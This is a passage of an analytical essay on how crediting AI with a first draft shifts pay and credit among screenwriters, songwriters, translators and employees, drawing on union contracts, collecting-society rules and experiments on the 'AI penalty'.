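Clients often pay less for revising existing work than for creating new work. A company that credits an AI with the first version can therefore offer the person who finishes the work a reviser's fee, even if she replaces nearly all of it. American screenwriters have a contract that prevents this, but most translators don't.

### What a screenwriter loses by coming second

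The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates a basic agreement every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios. Screenwriters depend on it heavily because their scripts are usually works made for hire, so the studio owns the copyright. The agreement sets a minimum fee for each kind of job. AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) and WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) give these figures for films until May 2027:

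| Job | Budget of $5 million or more | Smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Screenplay based on material the studio supplies | $103,822 | $50,448 |
| Page-one rewrite, replacing all or nearly all of a script | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Rewrite, with significant changes to plot or characters' relationships | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Polish, with changes to dialogue, narration or action | $23,077 | $15,148 |

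Suppose a studio has an AI generate a script and hires a writer to fix it. If the AI's script counts as an existing screenplay, the studio can pay her $46,152 for a rewrite. If it doesn't, she is the first writer and the studio owes her at least $126,899, more than two and a half times as much.

If a studio pays a first writer up to 225% of the minimum for a first draft (about $285,500 for an original script), it must also pay her to do a rewrite.

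### How screen credit becomes money

When a film appears on television or a streaming service, the studio owes the film's credited writers 1.2% of the distributor's receipts from those uses, but it owes them nothing for cinema showings. According to the screenwriter John August, a quarter of these residuals goes to the writers credited with the story and three-quarters to those credited with the screenplay. If a film brings in $20 million from television and streaming, its writers share $240,000. A writer with sole credit for both story and screenplay gets all of it.

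The studio proposes the credits, but under WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*, if a writer objects, three Guild members read the drafts without knowing who the other two are, and the studio has to accept their decision. Writers can also settle the credits among themselves if they all agree, and the studio may not suggest how. A carmaker has much more freedom over whom it names on a patent application than a studio has over credits.

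The arbiters compare each writer's drafts with the final script, looking at construction, scenes, characters and dialogue rather than just counting lines. On an original script, the first writer must contribute more than 33% to get screenplay credit, while a later writer must contribute at least 50%. The first writer is also guaranteed at least a shared story credit, however much others change the script.

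Suppose writer A turns the AI's script into a proper thriller, and writer B then rewrites it. A invented the story, but only 30% of the final screenplay is A's work. If A counts as the first writer, A gets the story credit and $60,000 of the residuals, and B gets the screenplay credit and $180,000. If A had written 40% of the final screenplay, A and B would share the screenplay credit, and A would get $150,000 in total.

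A would lose the guaranteed story credit if the AI's script counted as source material, like a novel that a studio has bought to adapt. The Guild's definition of source material includes material written outside its jurisdiction, so the script could easily have counted. A could still ask the arbiters for a "screen story" credit, but would have to show that the story was substantially new. If they refused, B would presumably collect all $240,000 as the only credited writer.

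The studio pays the same $240,000 either way. As with university royalties, crediting the AI moves money from one person to another. The studio saves on film residuals only if no human writer receives credit. Most of its saving comes from the lower fee.

Until this year, a television writer who adapted source material received a "Teleplay by" credit, which carried about two-thirds of the full fixed residual. For a one-hour episode on Netflix or another of the largest streaming services, the WGA puts the first year's payment at $23,216 under the old rule and $33,514 for full credit. A studio that could label an AI's outline as source material would have saved about $10,300 an episode, or $103,000 over a ten-episode season.

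Being the first writer also affects what the Guild calls separated rights, which the writer of an original story keeps under the agreement even though the studio owns the script. These rights can bring payments for sequels. A writer who has them also gets a credit on each sequel to a film for creating the characters.

### The Guild's AI terms of 2023

Article 72 of the 2023 agreement, set out in WGA (2023), removes the studio's reason to credit the AI. It says that an AI isn't a person and so isn't a writer, and that what it produces isn't "literary material", the agreement's term for writing that counts towards pay and credit. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated text to work from, it must tell her so, and the text

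- doesn't count as assigned material when the studio works out her fee;
- doesn't count as source material when the Guild decides the credits;
- can't disqualify her from separated rights.

In one example from the agreement, a studio gives writer A a complete AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay A the minimum for a screenplay plus the supplement for working without assigned material, which at current rates is $103,822 + $23,077 = $126,899. If the studio then asks writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum of $46,152, because B is revising a script written by a human.

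The rule also covers shorter AI-generated texts. If the AI supplies only a story for a one-hour network drama, the scriptwriter must receive the $47,460 minimum for story and teleplay together, instead of the $31,225 minimum for a teleplay alone.

The three rules apply only to unpublished and unexploited material, so a studio might try to avoid them by publishing the AI's text first, perhaps as a cheap e-book. The studios promised not to publish AI-generated material for that purpose, but a writer would have to prove the purpose, which could be hard if some people had read the e-book.

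A studio can't require writers to use a program that writes for them. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio consents, and the result then counts as their own literary material. The studio can refuse, for example because AI-generated passages might weaken its copyright in the script. That gives a writer who has already used AI a reason to hide it, although doing so would break the agreement.

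### What the 2026 agreement changed

The current agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections. Its only new AI clause, in WGA (2026), concerns training. A studio that licenses scripts to train an AI system must notify the Guild in writing and, if asked, discuss the licence with it, including any payment to writers. But the clause doesn't require payment. It also covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies whose systems are available to the public, so a studio that trains its own system on its writers' scripts doesn't have to notify the Guild.

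Some changes that don't mention AI may matter more for revisers' pay. One is a new minimum for page-one rewrites. Previously, a writer who replaced an entire human-written script could receive the same minimum as one who altered the plot. The new rate applies only if the contract uses the term "page-one rewrite", and it is still $69,399 below the minimum for an original screenplay. At minimum rates, a writer who replaces an AI script therefore earns more than twice as much as one who replaces a human-written script.

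The agreement also ended the lower television residual, so a writer with a "Teleplay by" credit now gets the full fixed amount as long as nobody else has a story credit. Article 72 had already barred studios from treating an AI's outline as source material, and doing so would now save them nothing on fixed residuals.

### How a studio could still save money

Article 72 protects the minimum fee, but many writers earn more than that. If a writer usually gets $250,000 for an original script, a studio can, without breaking the agreement, offer her $126,899 to work from an AI's draft. She can refuse, but then she depends on her own bargaining power. Original and adapted first drafts account for more than half of the nearly 800 high-budget deals in WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025).

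Article 72 does not stop a studio from filming an AI-written script without hiring a writer. The studio would owe no writing fee and, with no credited writer, no residuals. The obstacles are that the script may be poor and that copyright requires a human author, which would leave the script itself unprotected.

A dishonest studio could instead pass off the AI's script as a person's work. Under the Guild's manual, a script bought from someone who isn't a professional writer counts as source material. If the studio paid an acquaintance $5,000 to pose as the author of the AI's thriller, it could then hire a Guild member to rewrite the script for $46,152. It would save $75,747 on the writing fee but would break its duty to disclose the AI's part. A writer who suspected this would need evidence from inside the studio.

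A producer might also want to be treated as the writer of an AI's text. If the producer writes the prompts, has the studio's consent and signs a writing contract, the text counts as the producer's literary material, and the next writer is only a reviser. The studio saves nothing at minimum rates because it owes the producer the first writer's fee. But a professional who might have had the original assignment gets $46,152 instead of $126,899. Writers keep some protection because the Guild automatically reviews any writing credit a producer claims on a script that involved other writers.

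### Songwriters and their collecting societies

When a radio station, bar or streaming service plays a song, the songwriter usually gets paid through a collecting society. The society licenses all its members' songs together and divides the income according to how often each song was played and what shares its writers registered. An unregistered song earns nothing through the society.

On 28 October 2025, the two largest American performing rights societies, ASCAP and BMI, and their Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, announced a common approach to AI (BMI 2025). They accept songs that combine AI-generated music with "elements of human authorship" but refuse songs that are entirely AI-generated. *Songwriting 2.0*, a law review article, connects this to the U.S. Copyright Office's position that a work needs sufficient human expression for copyright protection.

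The definition sets no minimum percentage of human work. Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN will now accept registrations* reports that accepted songs join the full repertoire each society licenses. The announced terms contain no reduced rate for partly AI-generated songs, and there is nobody to receive a share for the AI, so a composer shouldn't lose part of her share for declaring that an AI supplied the drums and bass.

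The composer could still lose money to other people. Suppose a television company commissions a theme tune that earns $10,000 in performance royalties. Conventionally, half goes to the writers and half to the publisher, so a composer who is the only credited writer gets $5,000. If the company's music supervisor wrote the prompts for the AI-generated part, and demands and gets equal credit, the composer's share falls to $2,500. The composer can object that writing prompts doesn't make the supervisor an author, but she may not want to risk losing the company's next commission.

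The company would lose money by giving all the credit to the AI. Television companies often take the publisher's half of the royalties on music they commission. If the AI wrote the whole theme, nobody could register it, and the company would lose its own $5,000 as well as the composer's. It might not save on licences either, because many broadcasters pay a society one fee for its whole repertoire. A company that wanted to save money would do better to pay the composer a smaller commission and let her keep her royalties.

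It could in theory gain even more by claiming that someone on its staff had helped write an entirely AI-generated theme. Because the societies require no particular amount of human work, altering one melody might be enough to make the claim plausible. Other songwriters would then earn less per play. A society with $1 million to distribute for a million plays pays $1 per play. If wrongly registered AI songs add 100,000 plays and no extra income, that falls to about 91 cents.

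A songwriter can't easily be demoted from author to reviser, as a screenwriter can. If an AI produces a tune and she is the only person who reworks it creatively, only she can register it as a writer. The societies' policy determines which songs can earn money, but it doesn't stop a client from hiring her as an arranger for a flat fee and having her sign away any share of the royalties.

### Translators who correct machine output

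In most countries, a literary translator is the author of her translation, although the novel belongs to someone else. Most translators are freelancers and own the copyright at first, so they start from a stronger legal position than Hollywood screenwriters. But they usually have no agreement that sets minimum rates or defines who counts as the translator when a machine produces the first draft.

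Clients call correcting machine translation "post-editing" and pay less for it than for translation. Agencies had long paid translators less for sentences that their software recognized from earlier jobs, so they could easily extend the discount to machine translation. There is no standard rate, but agencies commonly offer half to three-quarters of their full price per word.

Suppose a publisher pays £100 per thousand words for a novel of 80,000 words, and the translation takes 400 hours. The translator earns £8,000, or £20 an hour. The publisher then offers her 60% of that fee, £4,800, to correct a machine translation of a similar book. If the corrections take more than 240 hours, she earns less per hour than before.

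| Speed of post-editing | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than translating | 400 | £12.00 |
| 36% faster | 294 | £16.33 |
| 67% faster | 240 | £20.00 |
| Twice as fast | 200 | £24.00 |

In an experiment by Toral, Wieling and Way (2018), six professional translators translated part of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan. They produced 36% more words an hour when they corrected the output of a neural system than when they translated from scratch. At that speed, a translator keeps the same hourly pay only if the per-word rate for correcting is at least 1/1.36, or about 74%, of the rate for translating from scratch. Translation software has improved greatly since then, so the time saved today may well be greater, at least for plain prose and common languages.

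Employers have a reasonable case for paying less when AI saves time. If post-editing takes half as long, a translator on 60% of the full rate earns more per hour than before, and the publisher may be able to afford to have more books translated. Paying her the full £8,000 would mean £40 an hour for easier work. The same objection applies to Article 72. A screenwriter who receives an excellent AI script and improves only the dialogue appears to be entitled to $126,899, more than five times the minimum for a polish.

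Translators reply that the client sets the discount before anyone knows how good the output is. A fluent machine translation can contain errors that a translator finds only by comparing it with the original, sentence by sentence. If it gets a character's way of speaking wrong, the translator may have to redo every conversation, and repairing a bad paragraph can take longer than writing a new one. Paying her by the number of words she changes doesn't solve this, because she still isn't paid for checking the sentences that turn out to be right.

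An hourly rate, or a price agreed after the translator has corrected a sample chapter, would be fairer. The client would still benefit from good software but could no longer pass the cost of bad software on to her. Even so, if she worked twice as fast, she would need nearly twice as many books to fill the same hours, and there may not be that many.

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't show how much of the loss came from lower rates for post-editing and how much from clients who no longer hired anyone.

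### What post-editing does to a translator's credit

A translator who edits machine output may also lose her claim to be the author. Copyright can protect the creative choices she makes when she rewrites the machine's sentences for rhythm and tone, but it probably doesn't protect her work if she only corrects names, tenses and a few misunderstandings. The publisher sees only the finished text, so a translator who wants to prove what she contributed should keep the machine's version as well as her own.

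When British libraries lend a translated book, the public lending scheme normally sets aside 30% of the author's payment for the translator. If a novel's loans bring in £3,000, the translator gets £900, but could lose it if the book credits only software.

Translators have more to lose under Germany's rules on fair pay for authors. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a literary translator on an ordinary page fee should also get 0.8% of a hardback's net retail price from the 5,000th copy. For a novel that sells 50,000 copies at a net price of €20, that comes to about €7,200. A post-editor who isn't an author couldn't claim this money.

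A publisher can credit a machine with translating most new books at little risk to its exclusive rights. The machine's translation of a new thriller may have no copyright, but a competitor still can't print it without infringing the copyright in the original novel. Dostoevsky's text is free for anyone to use, however, so only the translator's authorship can keep competitors from copying a new translation of *Crime and Punishment*. A publisher therefore has good reason to name a human translator for an old classic, and perhaps to exaggerate that person's part.

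### Whether the law or bargaining power decides

| | Screenwriters in the US | Songwriters | Freelance translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first owner of the copyright | Studio | Songwriter | Translator |
| Who settles the credit | Guild, if writers disagree | Writers, when they register shares | Usually the publisher, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Collective protection | Minimum fees and AI terms | Joint licensing of songs | Little or none |
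| Usual effect of an AI's first version on pay | None at minimum rates | None on the registered share; commission may fall | Lower rate per word |

Screenwriters have the best protection and translators the worst, the reverse of what would happen if copyright ownership decided who kept the money. This suggests that bargaining power matters more. A union contract gives screenwriters a first writer's fee, which no copyright statute requires, for work that may not involve writing a first version.

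The history of the negotiations supports this. In a summary of the talks on 1 May 2023, WGA (2023) reported asking for a guaranteed rewrite for anyone hired at less than 250% of the minimum. The studios refused and offered meetings to educate executives about unpaid work. They responded similarly to the WGA's AI proposals, offering annual meetings about technology. The writers then went on strike, and the Authors Guild reports that 146 days passed without a deal. By the end, the studios had accepted Article 72 and a guaranteed rewrite at up to 200% of the minimum. In 2026 they raised that limit to 225% and kept the AI terms, in an agreement that took about three weeks to negotiate, according to Fortune (2026).

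Copyright law also favoured the writers, so this isn't a clean test. In August 2023, during the strike, a federal court ruled that Stephen Thaler's AI-generated picture had no copyright. Studios that wanted to own their scripts already had a reason to keep people writing them, so the promise in Article 72 may have been a smaller concession than it seemed.

The German translators' royalty is a clearer exception. A court awarded it under a statute, and an individual translator can claim it without striking. But she has to sue or threaten to sue a publisher she may want to work for again, so even this right is worth more to a translator with other clients.

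The law also determines who may bargain collectively. American screenwriters can negotiate minimum fees together because they are employees under labour law. Freelance translators in the United States risk breaking competition law if they agree with each other to refuse post-editing at less than 75% of the full rate. European Union guidelines from 2022 allow self-employed people who work alone to negotiate collectively with larger clients, broadly those with at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. European translators could use these guidelines to demand a minimum rate for post-editing, or a right to see the machine's output before they accept a price. They would still need enough colleagues willing to turn down lower-paid work.

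## Experiments on pay and credit for workers who use AI

Most creative workers have no union agreement that sets their pay, and in all but a few countries they have no statutory right to extra pay. Their fees, bonuses and promotions depend on how much credit a client or manager thinks they deserve. Researchers have tested how AI use affects that judgment by asking people to pay or judge workers who did the same task with or without AI. People usually pay the AI users less, which researchers call the AI penalty.

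### How much less people pay AI users

Most of the evidence on pay comes from *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 studies with 4,956 participants. The amounts in the table come from an earlier version with 11 studies, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025). Participants decided what to pay a designer in the first study, set bonuses for freelancers and salaried staff in the third, and paid real money in the last two.

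| Recipient | Payment with AI | Payment without AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, hypothetical | $33 | $47 | 30% |
| Freelancer's bonus, hypothetical | $15 | $27 | 44% |
| Salaried employee's bonus, hypothetical | $16 | $31 | 48% |
| Worker in the first real-money study | $0.35 | $0.65 | 46% |
| Worker in the second real-money study | $2.28 | $3.27 | 30% |

People often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from how they behave. The reductions with real money fall in the same range as the hypothetical ones, so participants probably meant their hypothetical answers. But the real differences were 30 cents and 99 cents, and people might think harder before taking thousands of dollars from a colleague's annual bonus.

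The effect held across different tasks, types of worker and forms of payment, and regardless of how good participants thought the output was. Salaried staff lost at least as large a share of their bonus as freelancers did, so a steady job did not protect them when the payment was optional. But in the eighth study of the 2025 version, participants reduced pay less when the worker's contract restricted such cuts. This fits the experience of American screenwriters, whose union agreement stops a studio from paying them below the minimum because an AI wrote the first draft.

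### Why the AI user gets less

Kim and colleagues found that participants paid AI users less because they thought these workers deserved less credit. They tested this in two studies with a mediation analysis, which splits the pay gap into a part that runs through credit and a part that doesn't. The first part is

Gap explained by credit = fall in credit due to AI use × pay per point of credit

Suppose AI use lowers a designer's pay by $14 and their credit by 2 points on a ten-point scale. If each point of credit is worth $5 among designers who worked in the same way, the loss of credit explains $10 of the $14 gap. The method's weakness is that researchers can randomize which designer used AI but not how much credit a participant gives. A participant who wants to pay less for another reason may give a low credit score to justify it.

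The 2026 version also traces the penalty to two beliefs. Participants thought the AI user had put in less effort and had less agency, meaning that the central idea was less her own. Workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay.

Agency is close to what patent law calls conception, and there is a good case for paying less to someone who contributed fewer of the ideas. Lower effort is a weaker reason to pay someone less. A logo is no more useful to a client because the designer spent longer on it, and inventors have never had to show that their work was difficult for them.

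*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) looked at effort almost in isolation. Workers counted emojis in five picture grids and earned a £1 bonus if they got all five right. Some could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Another group of 491 British adults then learned how often each worker had pressed the button. They could spend up to 40p of their own money to destroy the worker's bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p, and they gained nothing.

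On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the AI. This rose to 14% for workers who had used it on one grid, 25% for three grids and 36% for all five. Destroying 36p cost about 7p. Counting emojis involves no ideas that anyone could claim, so participants were apparently punishing workers for saving effort. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how they would treat an illustrator, whose choices are visible in the result.

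In the ninth study of the 2025 version, participants did not pay a worker less when a colleague helped. This is the strongest sign that the AI penalty reflects more than the worker's smaller contribution, since a colleague's help also reduces that contribution. Participants may, however, have reasoned that a worker has to explain the job to a colleague and return the favour later.

### What people think of colleagues who use AI

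An impression that an employee is lazy can last for years, whereas a bonus is a single decision. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on such impressions, and Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected to look lazier, less competent and more replaceable, and were less willing to tell anyone about the tool. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from an AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and they did rate the AI users as the laziest and least competent. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

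In the next experiment, one group did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. A second group of 1,718 people played managers choosing whom to hire, and their own pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who never used AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to pick other users. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job suited AI, such as writing personalized emails, and AI users even had a slight advantage.

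A packaging designer can't count on that exception, because people may not think AI belongs in creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a set of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. They saw the writing as less authentic, and several attempts to reduce the penalty had little effect.

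In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The drop was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that age and sex didn't matter. If the engineers are more typical of real workplaces than Reif's participants, AI may widen the gap between men and women in credit for inventions.

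### Workers who hide AI and workers who exaggerate it

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether workers give up useful AI help to protect their reputation. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images for $10. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist then reviewed the freelancers, and the best 30% could repeat the job for $20.

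The specialist saw how many answers each worker got right and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was looking for the people likely to be most accurate in the same task with the same AI. Those whose switching was visible switched less often than the others (26.2% of cases versus 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform didn't help.

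The workers' caution turned out to be reasonable. Almog rehired some of them to rate others, and based each rater's pay on the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. The raters treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though they could see each candidate's accuracy and the candidates would have the same AI in the next job.

Suppose a freelancer can keep her AI use private. She gets $33 if she tells the client and $47 if she hides it, but nothing if the client finds out and refuses to pay. Hiding it earns her more on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 14/47, or about 30%. If discovery would also cost her $100 in future work, the limit falls to about 10%.

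Employees are also tempted to hide their use of AI. Researchers at HEC Paris studied 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm and concluded that employees who conceal their AI use may get better evaluations, according to Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI*. Trattner (2026) gives another reason for concealment in *The question behind AI panic*: someone who finishes in half the time may look replaceable. As with inventor pay, hiding AI use can leave the employer with a patent it can't defend.

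Other companies instead push their staff to use AI. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on their use of AI but gives them no credit for saving time, as Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Employees in such a workplace benefit from looking enthusiastic about AI. In *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, Hale (2026) describes employees who exaggerate how much AI has helped them.

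If a chassis engineer tries to impress her manager by emailing that an AI produced her whole design overnight, she may get a good grade for AI use but lose a claim to €250,000 in inventor pay. She might also come to believe that the design was the AI's work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to creative work they had made with AI than to work they had made alone, and rated it as less creative. An engineer who sees a design as only partly hers is likely to ask for less pay for it.

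### How a description moves credit

An employee can look like the creator of a work or just the operator of an AI, depending on how the same facts are described. Epstein and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment on this and reported in 2020 that describing an AI as an agent instead of a tool shifted credit for a picture away from the artist.

The more recent experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) concern blame for a crime, but they suggest why the description matters. In one version, an AI tells a person to make money and the person decides to do it by hacking into banks. Participants gave the person an average score of 92 for causing the harm and the AI 25. When the roles were reversed, they mostly blamed the AI. In both cases, they held the one who chose the method more responsible than the one who set the goal.

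If people give credit in the same way, a manager can shift it between a worker and an AI without lying. In an engineer's annual review, the manager could describe the same project as "She asked for a lighter chassis and the AI found one," which credits her only with setting the goal, or as "She rejected thirty-nine of the AI's designs and rebuilt the fortieth," which presents her as the one who decided.

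Workers make finer distinctions when they divide the credit themselves. He, Houde and Weisz (2025) found that the credit people gave an AI depended on the kind and size of its contribution and on whether the person or the AI had taken the initiative, according to the summary in Fang and Lee's *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025). Some people applied their own rules, so two honest colleagues could describe the same work differently. Writers in other studies were much less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator, so an employer has some reason to doubt writers' accounts too.

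The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* retells two workers' stories from Business Insider. One of them, Aubrey, spent more than a year on a project to speed up an expensive medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present it to senior leadership as if the chatbot Claude had done the work. She praised Claude but made clear that she had done most of the work, and her manager then told the room that she had built it in a minute with AI. Her annual review was lukewarm, and her manager admitted that the presentation had counted against her.

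Deepak, a software developer in India, began to credit his coding agents openly because he thought it was honest. He says his managers came to assume that all his good work was the machine's, and he thinks this held up a promotion. Both accounts lack the managers' side, and two cases aren't enough to establish how common such treatment is. They do show that workers can lose credit either because a manager takes it away or because they give away more than they intended.

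Managers who credit an AI may also get less effort from their employees. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same public health slogans, attributed to either an AI or a human professional. People who believed an AI had written the slogans were willing to put in 13% less extra effort, according to Smith (2026). These participants had no stake in the slogans, so employees whose own work is credited to software might react more strongly.

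Atlassian, which sells software for teams, recommends that workers describe AI as helping the team instead of saving their own time. That may well make a better impression, but the manager doesn't learn who did what.

### Would employers cut pay in the same way?

The 13 pay studies are the researchers' own experiments, although The Next Web calls them a meta-analysis of how managers mark down work. The participants weren't managers spending a company's budget. A real manager has to justify a bonus to a superior, and perhaps to the employee, and may have a fixed sum to distribute.

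When a manager has a fixed sum for bonuses, money cut from an AI user's bonus goes to the other workers, not the company. Suppose she has €30,000 for three designers and would normally give each of them €10,000. If she cuts the AI user's bonus by 44%, as participants did with freelancers, he gets €5,600 and the other two get €12,200 each. The company saves money only if she can hand back what she doesn't spend, or if the whole department uses AI and senior management shrinks the sum.

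A study of supervisors, who are closer to pay decisions, points the same way as the pay experiments. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports on research led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% when the employee had, even in workplaces that encouraged AI. But the supervisors didn't judge the report's quality or set the employee's pay. A supervisor could distrust an AI-written report because such reports often contain mistakes, and still reward an employee who had clearly checked hers.

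Most of the experiments also had people evaluate strangers. Jessica Reif, who led the work on social judgments, told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person. Someone with a ten-year reputation for hard work may be able to use AI without anyone thinking less of her. A new graduate has no such reputation to protect her and is more likely to need the credit.

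Competition for staff should limit the penalty as well. If an AI user produces twice as much and her employer halves her bonus, another company can offer her more. Small American firms shared the gains from valuable patents mainly with employees who would have been hard to replace. By the same logic, competition protects a designer whose skill makes the AI useful, but not one whose output any colleague could now produce.

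A lower price is also not always a penalty, because workers can earn more per hour if AI saves them enough time, as with translators who correct machine output. The designer in the first study would earn more per hour if AI saved her more than 30% of her time. Participants in these experiments usually couldn't know how many hours the work took, so they may have been guessing at a fair way to share the time saved.

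Workers who use AI sometimes deserve less credit. A person who types one instruction and sends off the first picture has contributed less than someone who drew it, and paying both the same would be unfair to the second. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that a person's contribution depends on whether her reasons shaped the work as it developed and whether she could turn the AI away from its default direction. The number of steps she performed doesn't settle this, nor does who had the first idea or the final say. By that standard, someone can write hundreds of prompts and still be choosing among options that the software provided.

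The pay experiments can't show how often people misjudge the credit a worker deserves, because they don't compare the credit each worker received with a measured contribution. Almog's second job comes closest. Raters could see how accurate each person had been and stood to earn more by choosing well, but they still marked people down for accepting good advice. In that narrow task, at least, the penalty was a mistake that also cost the raters money.

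The penalty may also shrink with time. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues and by Niszczota and Grützner, people who often used AI were less harsh towards others who used it. As more managers use AI every day, fewer of them may see using it as cheating. But better AI could increase the penalty, because a manager who has watched it produce a good design from one sentence has more reason to assume that it also produced the engineer's design.

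### Records of who did what

The Next Web quotes Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the pay studies, as saying that managers who hear only that someone used AI seem to assume it reduced the person's agency. Workers should therefore explain how they used it. This fits the finding that keeping creative control restores most of the lost pay, and it suggests that the label "made with AI" is close to the worst record a worker could have, because it leaves out how they used the AI.

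Companies can record how much workers use AI more easily than anything else about that use, but the amount is a poor measure of what the AI contributes. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Many stopped almost exactly at 200, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or irrelevant queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. A manager who used the original counts to measure the AI's contribution would have given it credit for many repeated or irrelevant queries.

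Software developers have slightly better records. The coding assistant Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author, but doesn't mark which parts of the code it wrote. OpenHands, an open-source coding platform, attaches a note to each line an AI wrote. IBM researchers have built an AI Attribution Toolkit. Users enter how much a chatbot generated and what a human checked, and the toolkit turns their answers into a written statement.

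Even a perfect list of AI-written lines can mislead. If the chassis engineer decides that one joint is too weak and tells the AI to redesign it, the AI produces the whole new joint and she writes only one sentence. But her reason for changing it is what matters for her pay and the patent. In Cao's view, a useful record would contain the options she rejected, why she rejected them and where she redirected the work. An entry might read: "Rejected designs 1 to 39, cannot be welded on our line. Kept 40, moved the rear joint 6 cm forward after the crash simulation." This takes her a minute to write and would be very hard to reconstruct two years later.

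Fang and Lee also list replaceability, which is whether the writer could have produced something similar without the AI. The same factor determines the engineer's share in the game-theoretic calculation of inventor pay. It can't be established from any log, so she would have to point to comparable work she did before she had the AI.

Mandatory disclosure can also discourage workers from using AI. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, told Business Insider that when the company required engineers to attribute code to AI, they stopped using AI because they didn't want Claude's name on their best work. Almog's experiment makes his account plausible, since it found the same behaviour when AI use was merely visible. But the specialist in that experiment saw only how often each worker had switched, not why. Nobody seems to have tested whether workers would be as wary of a record that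 also showed their good decisions.

A verifiable record of AI use slightly helps honest people who work without AI and hurts those who use it every time. In the emoji experiment, people destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker claimed not to have used the AI, and 9.7% when they knew the worker hadn't. For workers who had used it every time, people destroyed 32% of the bonus after a confession and 36% when the system had recorded the use.

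Prommer says crediting the result and leaving out the tool worked better at Adidas. That removes the stigma, but patent lawyers still need to know who had the idea. A company could keep the detailed record with the invention report or copyright file and base bonuses on what the work achieved. The manager who sets the bonus would then have no AI label to react to, and the engineer would have less reason to hide anything.

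The worker would need a copy of the record to defend her inventor pay. She should also be able to correct an entry when it is made, because a manager who writes "generated by AI" may believe it, and nobody else will remember the joint by the time her claim comes up.

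## Companies that credit their AI in public

Inside a company, credit given to the AI mostly affects one employee's bonus or promotion. Crediting the AI publicly can also attract customers and investors, so a company may exaggerate what its AI did even if doing so saves nothing on pay. Companies that sell AI have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because any discovery they credit to their software also advertises it.

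Publicity added €100,000 to the carmaker's incentive to credit the AI. Suppose instead that the AI's developer employed the chassis engineer, announced that its software had designed the chassis, and sold ten licences at €400,000 each as a result. The €4 million in sales would be sixteen times the engineer's inventor pay, so the developer would want to credit the AI even if it paid her in full.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has similarly linked its own research to sales. When it launched Claude Science, a product for the life sciences, it also announced an in-house programme to find drugs for neglected diseases. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic presented the programme partly as a way to gain credibility with the drug companies it was selling to.

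### What Anthropic said its agents found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents, copies of the model that each work through a task, had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that the agents first collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

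One report described a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sat beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the new system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

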